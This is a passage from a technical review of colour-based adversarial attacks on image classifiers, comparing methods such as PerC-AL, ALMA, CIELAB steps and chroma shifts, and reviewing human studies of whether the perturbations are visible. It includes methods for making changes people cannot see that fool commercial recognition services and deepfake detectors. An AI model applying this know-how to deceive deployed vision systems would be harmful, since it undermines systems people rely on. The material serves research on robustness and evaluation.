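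Rony and colleagues tested a harder case, networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels so that it resists small perturbations. They used two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. For each dataset, they attacked 1,000 images on one ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones, one trained against L2 perturbations and the other against L-infinity perturbations.

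The table gives the median colour difference for untargeted attacks. PerC-AL and ALMA ran for 1,000 steps. The colour version of Carlini-Wagner is Rony and colleagues' own and ran for 9 rounds of up to 1,000 steps.

| Dataset and network | Carlini-Wagner with CIEDE2000 | PerC-AL | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity | 2.12 | 5.82 | 2.08 |
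| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | 1.63 | 4.83 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 0.93 | 2.72 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, trained against L2 | 1.64 | 6.07 | 1.34 |
| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity | 2.05 | 6.12 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet, combined | 1.39 | 3.42 | 0.63 |

The combined figures are geometric means, the cube root of the three medians multiplied together. ALMA's 0.63 on ImageNet is therefore not typical of any network, since it mixes one network that is very easy to fool with two that are much harder. (The paper's table of separate ImageNet results has a CIFAR-10 caption, but it lists the ImageNet networks and its values reproduce the combined ImageNet figures.)

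ALMA beat PerC-AL in every comparison, by factors of about 3 to 8. Part of this gap may come from the errors in PerC-AL's code. On three of the four adversarially trained networks, PerC-AL's median was worse with 1,000 steps than with 100. An attack that returns the best image it has found should rarely get worse with more steps, but it easily could if it uses a faulty score to pick that image.

The colour version of Carlini-Wagner is a fairer comparison because it used the corrected formula. It needed about six times as much colour difference as ALMA on the ordinary ImageNet network, 22% and 40% more on the defended ImageNet networks, and only 2% to 3% more on the defended CIFAR-10 networks. ALMA also used less than a fifth as many passes through the classifier. With only 100 steps, ALMA is less dependable. Its median colour difference on the CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity was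 then 3.65, compared with 2.12 for Carlini-Wagner, which had a much larger budget.

The scale of these medians is unclear, so they cannot be reliably compared with the customary threshold of 1. Rony and colleagues say they use the accumulated version of CIEDE2000 from Zhao and colleagues, which would make the numbers C2 values. But PerC-AL's 1.07 on the ordinary ImageNet network would then be 25 times smaller than its C2 on Inception V3. If 1.07 is instead a difference per pixel, it is 12 times larger than the per-pixel difference on Inception V3. Different networks and image sizes could hardly explain either gap.

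Whether the changes are visible depends on the scale. If 6.12 is a C2 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for this kind of network, the difference is 0.03 per pixel, which is invisible. If 6.12 is already a difference per pixel, anyone would see the change at a glance. The medians can be used to rank attacks on the same network, but not to tell whether a person would notice the changes in any of the images.

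Ratios between networks avoid the problem because a constant scale cancels out. On ImageNet, adversarial training against L2 raised the colour difference that ALMA needed about tenfold, and training against L-infinity raised it about elevenfold. When ALMA minimised L2 instead, the L2 it needed rose about eightfold and fivefold, respectively. On CIFAR-10, training also raised the colour difference by a larger factor than the L2.

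Defences built for RGB norms protected against colour attacks at least as well, in relative terms, as against L2 attacks. This counts against the hope that colour attacks would get around such defences. If they found invisible changes outside the region a defence covers, they would need about as little colour difference on a defended network as on an ordinary one. Rony and colleagues do not score their L2 attacks with CIEDE2000 or their colour attacks with L2, so their results cannot show how much using the colour formula reduces the colour difference an attacker needs.

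### A comparison on measures that neither attack minimised

Luo and colleagues offer a partial way out of the circularity. Their attack, SSAH, targets the network's internal description of an image instead of its logits, pushing it away from that of the original image and towards that of a very different one. It also penalises changes to the image's low-frequency component, the broad shapes and shading that remain when fine detail is removed. With their filter, removing the detail amounts to replacing each 2-by-2 block of pixels with its average. They argue that people notice changes to this component more than changes to edges and texture.

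This gives them a score for other attacks. Low-frequency distortion is the L2 distance between the original and altered images after the detail has been removed from both. They also report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two whole sets of images by how a network describes them. Lower is better for both. The results below are for untargeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

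| Attack | Success rate | L2 | C2 | Low-frequency distortion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.27% | 1.51 | 152.51 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
| PerC-AL | 98.78% | 4.35 | 90.62 | 1.59 | 11.56 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 124.32 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

PerC-AL has the lowest C2, as it was designed to, but its low-frequency distortion is more than twice that of Carlini-Wagner. SSAH's very low distortion is expected, since SSAH minimises almost the same quantity. Comparing PerC-AL with Carlini-Wagner is more informative because neither minimises low-frequency distortion or FID. Their FID scores are nearly equal on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, PerC-AL has worse low-frequency distortion and FID than Carlini-Wagner.

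PerC-AL's higher low-frequency distortion is only weak evidence against the claim that colour distance hides large changes, because the measure is flawed. Like any RGB norm, it counts a change in blue as heavily as the same change in green, and it grows with the size of the perturbation. As a share of L2, PerC-AL's low-frequency distortion is lower than Carlini-Wagner's (37% against 44%). PerC-AL therefore did not favour broad, smooth changes. It made larger changes overall, as it was designed to do.

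The attack settings make the result harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner with a confidence margin of 40 but do not mention one for PerC-AL. A margin enlarges the perturbation, so it probably inflated Carlini-Wagner's C2 and makes its lower low-frequency distortion more impressive. They also ran PerC-AL untargeted, but with the long colour steps that Zhao and colleagues used for targeted attacks. PerC-AL's L2 of 4.35 is more than eight times what Zhao and colleagues found for untargeted attacks on Inception V3, so it may have performed well below its best.

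Luo and colleagues also tested PerC-AL against two defended networks, with every change capped at 8 levels out of 255, and it hardly worked. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a network trained with the feature-scattering method fell from 89.98% to 89.80% under PerC-AL, but to 60.60% under Carlini-Wagner. Rony and colleagues, by contrast, report that PerC-AL fooled both of their defended CIFAR-10 networks on every image. The cap could explain the difference. PerC-AL stops just past the boundary between two labels and relies on a few large changes, so reducing those changes could easily restore the correct label.

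Finally, they attacked 200 ImageNet photographs using ResNet-152 and sent the altered images to three commercial image-recognition services. PerC-AL fooled Microsoft Azure on 15.45% of the images, Tencent Cloud on 18.61% and Baidu AI Cloud on 18.81%, compared with 13.82%, 21.71% and 27.72% for Carlini-Wagner. The Azure and Baidu percentages fit totals of 123 and 101 images, presumably the ones each service had labelled correctly before the attack. If so, PerC-AL fooled Azure on two more images than Carlini-Wagner did and Baidu on nine fewer. These results don't show the better transferability that Zhao and colleagues found.

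### More recent work

Newer attacks mostly use other measures of similarity. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) mentions PerC-AL as a colour-based attack that needs manual tuning, but leaves it out of the main comparison. That comparison covers seven existing attacks on adversarially trained networks, scored with FID, SSIM and LPIPS. One of the seven is *AdvAD* (2025), a diffusion-based attack whose paper cites Zhao and colleagues.

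They tried several settings for the old Carlini-Wagner attack and kept the best. On a defended ImageNet network, it fooled the classifier on 98.5% of images with an SSIM of 97.75 out of 100, compared with 89.2% and 71.30 for AdvAD. An attack that minimises plain L2 can therefore beat newer attacks designed to be imperceptible, at least by these scores. Any advantage claimed for a colour attack depends on how carefully researchers tuned the L2 attack they compared it with. Zhao and colleagues made some effort to tune theirs, trying five starting weights for Carlini-Wagner.

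Researchers have also used C2 to evaluate images that no colour attack produced. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) compares kinds of noise that people can add to their pictures to stop an image generator from learning from them. It measures how visible the noise is with the L2 norm of the per-pixel CIEDE2000 differences, along with SSIM, LPIPS and a pixel-level score. This is less circular than scoring PerC-AL with C2, as long as the noise was not made by minimising colour difference, but it still assumes that C2 tracks what people see.

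Zhao, Rony and Luo and their colleagues tested PerC-AL only on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Vision transformers split an image into patches and compare the patches with each other. They may weight the colour channels differently, and the reduction in colour difference depends on those weights, so the halving of C2 on Inception V3 may not occur on transformers.

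## Simpler colour spaces, texture weighting and shifted colour channels

CIEDE2000 is awkward for an attacker to optimise. It also scores each pixel on its own, so a change in a plain green wall counts as much as the same change in a hedge of the same green. Some attacks return to the simpler CIELAB distance to make optimisation easier, and some address the per-pixel scoring by steering changes towards edges and texture. Others avoid colour-difference formulas and shift an image's colour channels slightly while keeping its brightness channel in place.

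### Fixed steps in CIELAB

Bassett and Graves (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, chose the 1976 distance for speed. They rejected CIEDE2000 because it is complicated to calculate, is not convex, and is not a straight-line distance in any colour space. Under the 1976 distance, the colours within a given distance of a pixel form a ball in CIELAB, so there is a simple formula for the step that changes the classifier's output most.

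Their attack adapts the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that I-FGSM repeats:

1. Convert the image to CIELAB.
2. Compute how the classification loss changes with each pixel's L*, a* and b*, working back through the classifier and the conversion to RGB.
3. Rescale each pixel's gradient to a length α, and move the pixel by that amount in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Convert the image back to RGB, and repeat.

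With an α of 2, a pixel whose gradient is (0.3, 0, 0.4) moves by 1.2 in L* and 1.6 in b*. The paper's formula adds the gradient, but its stated aim is to minimise the loss, so the step should be subtracted. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by α, however little it matters to the classifier. The formula limits each step but not the total, so after ten steps a pixel could be up to 10α from its original colour. Bassett and Graves say that other attacks could use the same limits, including DeepFool, which steps repeatedly towards an estimate of the boundary between labels.

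A blue shift of 1 CIELAB unit gives a CIEDE2000 difference of about 1 on a mid-grey but only about 0.2 on the vivid green patch. A single α for the whole image is therefore either too large for the greys or needlessly small for the vivid colours.

The edge-aware version multiplies α at each pixel by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight comes from a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply the image changes around a pixel. A smooth sky has weights near 0, so the attack barely changes it.

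Bassett and Graves tested their attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs that Inception V3 had classified correctly. They allowed 5 steps for untargeted attacks and 10 for targeted ones, which all aimed at the label "coffee mug". They also compared perturbation sizes on a photograph of a submarine. The L-BFGS attack, the earliest on deep networks, penalises L2 distance.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success | L1 on the submarine | L2 on the submarine | Average GPU time |
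|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 92% | 100% | 538 | 1.89 | 0.52 s |
| FGSM | 100% | 100% | 1,558 | 3.82 | 0.29 s |
| CIELAB steps | 100% | 100% | 1,595 | 3.83 | 0.35 s |
| CIELAB steps with edge weights | 91% | 91% | 987 | 3.77 | 0.36 s |

Working in CIELAB adds little time and leaves the size of the RGB change almost the same as FGSM's, so any benefit has to come from choosing better colours. Edge weighting cuts the total change (L1) by 38% but hardly affects L2, because it makes larger changes to fewer pixels. It failed on 9 of the 100 photographs, though both the targeted and untargeted versions failed on only 3.

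There is little evidence on how visible the changes are. Bassett and Graves saw flaws in the sky of the submarine image with every attack except the edge-weighted one. For the 100 photographs, they used Neural Image Assessment (NIMA), a network that predicts how people would rate an image's quality, instead of a large human study. The edge-weighted attack changed NIMA's rating least. But NIMA rates one image at a time, so a change that is obvious beside the original might not affect its rating. It is also a neural network, so adversarial noise could affect its rating in ways unrelated to what people see.

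The edge-weighted attack also reduced a deepfake detector's average precision from 0.982 to 0.37 on 5,405 real and faked faces, which is worse than guessing. This took 15 steps with an α of 10. If α is in ordinary CIELAB units, a single step could move a pixel on a strong edge by 10 units, a difference that is easy to see on a uniform patch. The paper shows an example face but gives no visibility score for the set.

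CIELAB distance is still in use. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which studies adversarial patches on traffic signs, penalises a patch when its average CIELAB colour is too far from that of the surrounding ring. A patch of alternating light and dark squares could match its surroundings on average and still stand out. The paper also gives a poor example against RGB distance, claiming that RGB wrongly puts two reds, (255, 0, 0) and (200, 0, 0), further apart than a dark red and an olive, (128, 0, 0) and (128, 128, 0). The RGB distances are 55 and 128, so RGB correctly puts the two reds closer together.

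### Texture weights on CIEDE2000

Zhao and colleagues kept CIEDE2000 and added texture to PerC-AL. They compute the standard deviation of the pixel values in the 3-by-3 window around each pixel, separately for each colour channel. They clip the highest 5% of these values, so that a few extreme ones do not set the scale, and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1. If σ is the result, the attack then minimises

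$$C_2^{\text{texture}} = \sqrt{\sum_i \big((1-\sigma_i)\,\Delta E_{00,i}\big)^2}.$$

A patch of 100 pixels with a difference of 6 each still scores 60 in a flat region, where σ is 0. The score falls to 30 where σ is 0.5 and to 6 where σ is 0.9.

In the most textured areas, σ is 1 and the weight is 0, so the attack can change those pixels by any amount without raising its colour-difference score. Clipping makes this more common by giving the top 5% of the map the same value. The weights affect only the steps that reduce colour difference. The steps that fool the classifier still add noise to smooth regions, and the colour steps then remove that noise first. The formula needs one weight per pixel, but the map has one per channel, and the paper does not explain how to combine them.

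Zhao and colleagues tested this version on one photograph, with a confidence margin of 40. In a side-by-side comparison with plain PerC-AL, they report smaller changes in smooth regions and larger, barely visible ones in busy regions. They give no success rates, perturbation sizes or observer judgments, and recommend further study. The example shows that the weights move the noise as intended, but not how much less visible the noise becomes or whether the attack becomes weaker on other classifiers.

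A Sobel filter and a local standard deviation both give high values to foliage and to a single sharp outline between two flat areas, although foliage and outlines may not hide noise equally well. Some recent work instead uses maps of just-noticeable differences, which estimate how much each pixel can change before anyone sees it. *SEGA* (2025), an attack on networks that rate image quality, uses such a map to discard changes where they would be easy to see. *IAP* (2025) multiplies each change inside an adversarial patch by an estimate of the eye's sensitivity at that point.

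*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) hides watermarks using a texture map based on local brightness and contrast. It also rescales the colour channels, because people notice shifts in red and green more than in blue. This fixed allowance for blue is much cruder than CIEDE2000, which gives the same blue step a far larger colour difference on grey than on vivid green.

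### Moving colour while brightness stays in place

Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, use the fact that people see less detail in colour than in brightness, which JPEG compression also relies on. They convert the image to YUV, where Y is a greyscale version of the image and U and V hold the colour. They then shift the positions of U and V by small distances and leave Y unchanged.

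The attack searches for a flow field, which gives each pixel a vertical and a horizontal offset to the position its new colour comes from. Since that position usually falls between pixels, the attack takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. Suppose a pixel's U value is 40, its right-hand neighbour's is 80, and the shift is a quarter of a pixel to the right. The new value is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50. If the neighbour's value were also 40, the value would stay at 40. The attack therefore leaves flat areas unchanged without a texture weight.

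The method adapts stAdv, an earlier attack that shifts all three channels. Shifting brightness can visibly bend outlines, so stAdv needs a penalty that makes neighbouring pixels move together. Aydin and colleagues dropped the penalty and also tested a subpixel version, which keeps each component of the shift below one pixel.

Keeping Y constant does not keep lightness constant, because Y is a weighted sum of the stored RGB values, not of the light they produce. Pure red (255, 0, 0) and dark grey (76, 76, 76) have almost the same Y, but their CIELAB lightness is about 53 and 32. Moving colour across a border between red and grey can therefore change how light the pixels look.

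These are the results on the competition photographs that Zhao and colleagues also used, with Inception V3 as the classifier. DISTS, like LPIPS, compares images through a neural network's features, and lower scores mean more similar images. (The paper's text and table captions disagree about whether these attacks were targeted.)

| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift, subpixel | 86.8% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
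| Colour shift, unrestricted | 96.1% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| stAdv | 98.8% | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.013 | 0.009 |

The colour shift clearly beats stAdv on both LPIPS and DISTS, but its lead over Carlini-Wagner is small. On CIFAR-10, the subpixel version tied with Carlini-Wagner at 0.006 for LPIPS and 0.019 for DISTS, but it fooled the classifier on 88.8% of images, while Carlini-Wagner fooled it on all of them. Aydin and colleagues average each attack's scores only over the images where it succeeded, which probably favours an attack that fails on the hardest ones. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* avoids this problem by also comparing attack conditions on the images where all of them succeeded.

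They also removed images with little colour before testing (97 of the 1,000 competition photographs and 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images), so the success rates apply only to colourful images. Converting an image to greyscale should remove nearly all of the attack, since Y never changes, but the conversion also lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 79.5% on the competition photographs and from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10.

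The attack also worked on three adversarially trained networks with changes capped at 8 levels out of 255. The unrestricted version fooled them on 73%, 67% and 95% of images, compared with 66%, 68% and 91% for Carlini-Wagner.

Aydin and colleagues then showed 77 people a series of images, each beside its original, and asked whether each image was the same as the original or slightly distorted. People answered "the same" for 87% of the unaltered images, 78% of the colour-shifted ones and 51% of those from stAdv.

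### The same shift in CIELAB

Two members of the group, Aydin and Temizel (2023), extended the method in *Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces*. They shifted either a* and b* in CIELAB or Cb and Cr, the digital counterparts of U and V. Shifting a* and b* keeps CIELAB lightness constant, at least until the image is converted back to RGB. They made targeted attacks on Inception V3 with all 1,000 competition photographs, including the grey ones, at confidence margins of 0 and 10. The table gives the mean distortion of the successful attacks at a margin of 10. The last column is 1 minus SSIM, so lower is better there too.

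| Channels moved | Shift limit | Success, margin 0 | Success, margin 10 | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | None | 100% | 100% | 0.327 | 0.321 |
| Cb and Cr | None | 95.0% | 83.8% | 0.019 | 0.067 |
| a* and b* | None | 95.7% | 87.3% | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| RGB | Under 1 pixel | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.222 | 0.220 |
| Cb and Cr | Under 1 pixel | 86.1% | 47.0% | 0.012 | 0.050 |
| a* and b* | Under 1 pixel | 89.2% | 53.2% | 0.014 | 0.056 |

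The RGB attack does much worse here, with an LPIPS about 17 times that of the Cb and Cr version. But it is stAdv without its smoothness penalty, which Aydin and Temizel removed "for a fair comparison". In the 2021 experiment on the same photographs, stAdv had an LPIPS of 0.021 and the unrestricted colour shift had 0.009. Other settings, including the confidence margin, may also have differed, but a gap of roughly two times is more believable than 17.

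The attack fails on the roughly 3.2% of photographs that are fully grey, because moving their colour has no effect. Photographs with one dominant colour are also hard to attack. CIEDE2000 attacks have difficulty near grey too, but they can still fool the classifier there by making a more visible change.

JPEG compression causes another difficulty because it often stores one colour value for each 2-by-2 block of pixels. Many neighbouring pixels therefore already have nearly the same colour, and shifting the colour channels by less than a pixel changes little. Aydin and Temizel think this explains why the subpixel success rates fall sharply at a margin of 10. They suggest that storing colour at a lower resolution could be an effective defence.

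The colour shift can also produce combinations of brightness and colour that no RGB value can represent. Clipping these back into range changes their brightness, and Aydin and Temizel found visible flaws, especially at borders between red and grey.

### Taking colour out of existing noise

In *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images*, Aksoy and Temizel (2019) consider the image puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, where adversarial noise should confuse a bot without distracting the user. Attacks on RGB change each channel separately, which produces coloured speckle. Aksoy and Temizel argue that classifiers get most of their information about shape and texture from brightness, so an attack should concentrate its noise there.

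Their method works on the output of any attack. It converts the noise to YUV, multiplies the U and V parts by a factor α between 0 and 1, and fades all the noise towards the edges of the image, on the assumption that the object is near the centre. If the result still fools the classifier, the method weakens the original attack and repeats the process. Reducing the colour noise often requires more noise in Y to compensate.

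They tested FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and an iterative version of FGSM with momentum, each on three ImageNet networks. The method lowered L2 by 5.88% to 41.27%, and by 22% on average. Much of this reduction is unrelated to colour. In the best case, FGSM on a ResNet-50, the baseline L2 was 40.78. Fading alone lowered it to 30.19, with α at 1, which leaves the colour noise at full strength. The best α lowered it to 23.95. For FGSM on Inception V3, an α of 1 gave the lowest L2, so reducing the colour noise did not help.

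Aksoy and Temizel judge that the images look better and have less colour noise, but they ran no observer study, and a lower L2 is weak evidence that people see less of the perturbation.

### Conflicting assumptions about the eye

The methods disagree about which changes people overlook, and most rely on computed scores to show that they are right.

| Method | Changes it assumes people overlook | Evidence on visibility |
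|---|---|---|
| Bassett and Graves | Short CIELAB steps, especially at edges | Example images, NIMA ratings |
| Texture-weighted PerC-AL | Small CIEDE2000 differences, and larger ones in busy areas | One example image |
| Aydin and colleagues | Colour moved a short distance with Y fixed | LPIPS, DISTS, 77 observers |
| Aydin and Temizel | The same, with Y or L* fixed | LPIPS, SSIM, multi-scale SSIM |
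| Aksoy and Temizel | Brightness noise, compared with coloured speckle | L2, example images |

The methods disagree most over whether to hide noise in brightness or in colour, and CIEDE2000 suggests that the better choice depends on the pixel. Raising all three channels of a mid-grey by 5 levels changes only its lightness and gives a colour difference of about 1.9. Raising blue alone by 9 levels has almost the same L2 and gives about 5.0. But on the vivid green patch, the blue change scored far less than the green one, which mostly affected lightness. By this measure, Aksoy and Temizel's choice of brightness suits greyish pixels and the colour shift suits vivid ones. The comparison is incomplete because CIEDE2000 describes uniform patches, while the colour shift relies on people seeing fine colour detail poorly.

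Other quality scores are inconclusive. *Anti-I2V* (2026) alters photographs in CIELAB to stop image-to-video generators from animating them. Its SSIM of 0.80 was the lowest of the six methods compared. The paper attributes this to SSIM and a pixel-error score being poor guides to human vision. That may be true, but the method's LPIPS of 0.200 was also only third best, behind scores of 0.191 and 0.192.

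*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) warns that quality scores can give conflicting results for adversarial images and that attackers can optimise against the scores. It therefore reports nine scores. It lists CIEDE2000 as a suitable measure but does not report it.

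## What people see when they are asked

No published study appears to have shown observers adversarial images made under a CIEDE2000 or CIELAB limit, or to have measured how well CIEDE2000 predicts whether people see adversarial noise. The nearest evidence comes from studies of recoloured images and of noise with a known RGB limit. The results of these studies depend heavily on what the researchers asked and how they showed the images.

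### What a visibility study has to settle

Observers can name the object in a picture, judge whether it looks realistic, or say whether it has been altered or differs from the original. The same image can do well on one task and badly on another. Sharif and colleagues asked people to name objects. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) also uses naming, with ten labels and a "Cannot tell" button. Without the button, someone who recognised nothing and guessed would still be right 10% of the time. The button makes recognition easier to measure, but it doesn't show whether people can see the noise.

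Judging realism is also different from spotting a change. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced stAdv, showed 93 online workers an altered image and its original for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. Across 2,740 choices, they picked the altered image 47% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The observers in the study by Aydin and colleagues, who had the originals beside them, accepted only 51% of stAdv images as the same. The two studies may have used different stAdv settings, but a photograph with slightly bent outlines can also look realistic and still be visibly different from the original.

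Showing people the original as well as the altered image makes changes easier to find. This suits a test of CIEDE2000, which scores the difference between two colours seen side by side. Showing the altered image alone is closer to real use, since a person who checks uploaded photographs rarely has the originals. An attack that people notice with the original in view could go unnoticed without it.

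In a yes-or-no test, the result depends on how readily people say yes. In *SSTA* (2023), just over 20 participants had 100 seconds per image, with the original on the left, and judged the altered images to be unmodified 88.98% of the time. Aydin's observers gave that answer for 87% of unaltered images, so by their standard the alterations in *SSTA* would be invisible. If *SSTA*'s participants had accepted 99% of unaltered images, 88.98% would mean that they noticed about one altered image in ten. A yes-or-no study therefore needs to test the same people on unaltered images.

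A forced choice between two images avoids most of this problem, because guessing is right 50% of the time however cautious people are. A study also benefits from including a change that everyone should see. *IAP* reports that 28 people with a machine-learning background detected its adversarial patch 4.2% of the time and an ordinary patch 94.5% of the time. The high rate for the ordinary patch shows that they were paying attention.

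Viewing conditions can affect whether people notice a change. A small patch in a photograph is easier to miss in two seconds than in 100. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) describes a laboratory study with controlled lighting, grey walls and a viewing distance of about seven times the height of the picture. After tests of colour vision and sharpness of sight, participants saw each altered image beside its original and rated the change on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible".

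Online studies reach more people but lose much of this control. This is a particular problem for colour attacks because CIEDE2000 can shift changes into the blue channel, and many people use screen filters that reduce blue light.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

If observers rate altered images slightly below real ones but the difference is not statistically significant, the alterations may still be visible. The study may have been too small to detect a real difference. With 100 forced choices, a result of exactly 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

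A large study can detect a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter. The stAdv result of 47% comes from 2,740 choices, so its standard error is about 1 percentage point and it is about three standard errors below 50%. People could therefore tell the images apart slightly better than chance, but the paper's description of them as almost indistinguishable can also be correct. This calculation treats the choices as independent, although each worker made many of them.

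An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than an amount that the researchers chose in advance, called the equivalence margin. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test tries to rule out that real images score higher than altered ones by more than the margin, and the other tries to rule out the reverse. The images count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. These are four invented results on a rating scale with an equivalence margin of 0.2 points:

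| Real minus altered | Standard error | p-value, ordinary test | p-value, equivalence test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Study too small to tell |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.001 | Equivalent |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | Different, but within the margin |
| 1.10 | 0.10 | below 0.001 | 1.000 | Clearly different |

The ordinary test gives a non-significant result for both of the first two studies, but only the second shows that the images are equivalent.

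The stAdv images would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points on either side of 50%, but would fail with a margin of 3 points. Researchers therefore have to justify the margin and choose it before they see the data.

### SCOOTER

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, built a study procedure around the equivalence test and used it on six attacks. All six are unrestricted, meaning that no Lp norm limits how far they change the pixels. Three of them recolour images:

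- SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of an image in HSV, a simple colour space, and leaves the third coordinate, value, unchanged.
- cAdv recolours parts of an image with a neural network built for colourising pictures.
- NCF recolours each part with colours that are realistic for that kind of object or surface.

The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

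None of the study's six attacks limits or penalises the CIEDE2000 colour difference. Keeping HSV value constant is not a substitute for such a limit, because value is only the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. Pure blue and white have the same value, but their CIELAB lightness is 32 and 100 respectively. Fazlija and colleagues mention the attacks by Zhao, Liu and Larson among those with a perceptual limit. They call such limits more promising than Lp norms but exclude these attacks to concentrate on unrestricted ones.

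About 600 people were invited through Prolific, a recruitment site, and 346 passed all the checks. Participants first had to identify digits in images modelled on the standard dot test for colour blindness. About one in six failed, although all had reported normal colour vision. Some were probably inattentive rather than colour-blind. Participants then had to find the altered picture in at least five of six pairs.

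The remaining participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time and without the originals, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person saw images from only one attack. Six more images served as attention checks.

The attacks had to fool a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels out of 255. These are the results:

| Attack | Method | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Gap |
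|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Recolouring | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolouring | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 rating points. Failure alone would show only that equivalence was unproven, but the p-value for the hypothesis that real images score more than 0.2 points higher than altered ones was 1.000 for every attack. The data therefore almost rule out a gap below 0.2, and on average people did see the alterations.

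The margin of 0.2 may not be the smallest difference that matters in practice, because it is based on how much groups of people disagree about real photographs. Fazlija and colleagues drew random groups of 50 participants from the three recolouring studies, 50 million times for each study, and recorded how much the average rating of real photographs varied. The widest range was 0.75 to 1.11, from which they took a margin of 0.2 on either side. Doubt about the margin doesn't affect the verdict, since the smallest gap was more than five times as large.

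A seventh study tested an attack designed to transfer from other classifiers. The attack's gap was 1.01, close to AdvPP's, but it fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of the images.

Several features of the study limit how far the result applies. Participants learned from the instructions to look for unnatural colours, noise and sharpened edges, so they were probably more alert than ordinary viewers. Their screens varied, their median age was 29, and South Africans were over-represented. Ratings also depended on the other images in the session, which makes comparisons between attacks less certain. People who saw AdvPP or ACA images rated real photographs lower than people in the other studies did.

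The result for cAdv conflicts with earlier evidence. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced the attack, 598 online workers saw each pair of images for three seconds and picked the cAdv image as the realistic one 47.6% of the time. In SCOOTER, cAdv images scored near the bottom of the scale. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that their robust classifier may have forced the attack to make more obvious changes. The longer viewing time and the training may also have helped people find them. A claim that an attack is invisible therefore holds only for a particular classifier and task.

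### Computed scores against the ratings

Fazlija and colleagues also checked 15 full-reference metrics against the human ratings, image by image. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a metric and the observers put the images in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| Attack | Best metric | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | TOPIQ | 0.46 |
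| DiffAttack | TOPIQ | 0.27 |
| cAdv | PieAPP | 0.17 |
| NCF | PSNR | 0.15 |
| ACA | TOPIQ | 0.14 |
| AdvPP | TOPIQ | 0.10 |

Only one of these correlations is above 0.3, even though the table shows the best of 15 metrics for each attack. TOPIQ, which uses a neural network to score image quality, did best overall, but its correlation for cAdv was slightly negative. PSNR, the best metric for NCF, is only the average squared RGB error on a logarithmic scale.

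The 15 metrics tested included SSIM and LPIPS but not CIEDE2000, so the study gives no direct evidence on how well CIEDE2000 would have done. The small number of ratings per image also lowered the correlations. The 1,839 rated NCF images received about 3,050 ratings, an average of fewer than two each.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can rate images, was not a reliable replacement for people. It rated about 90% of the images from the three recolouring attacks negatively, but only 29% of those from AdvPP. Fazlija and colleagues suggest using it as a first check because it costs about $5 per attack, compared with £215 for a study with people.

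### Noise with a known RGB limit

Other studies asked people about noise with an L-infinity limit of 1 to 16 levels out of 255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 online participants images with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels and asked whether the images had been perturbed. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations and began to notice perturbations with some consistency at 4 and 8 levels.

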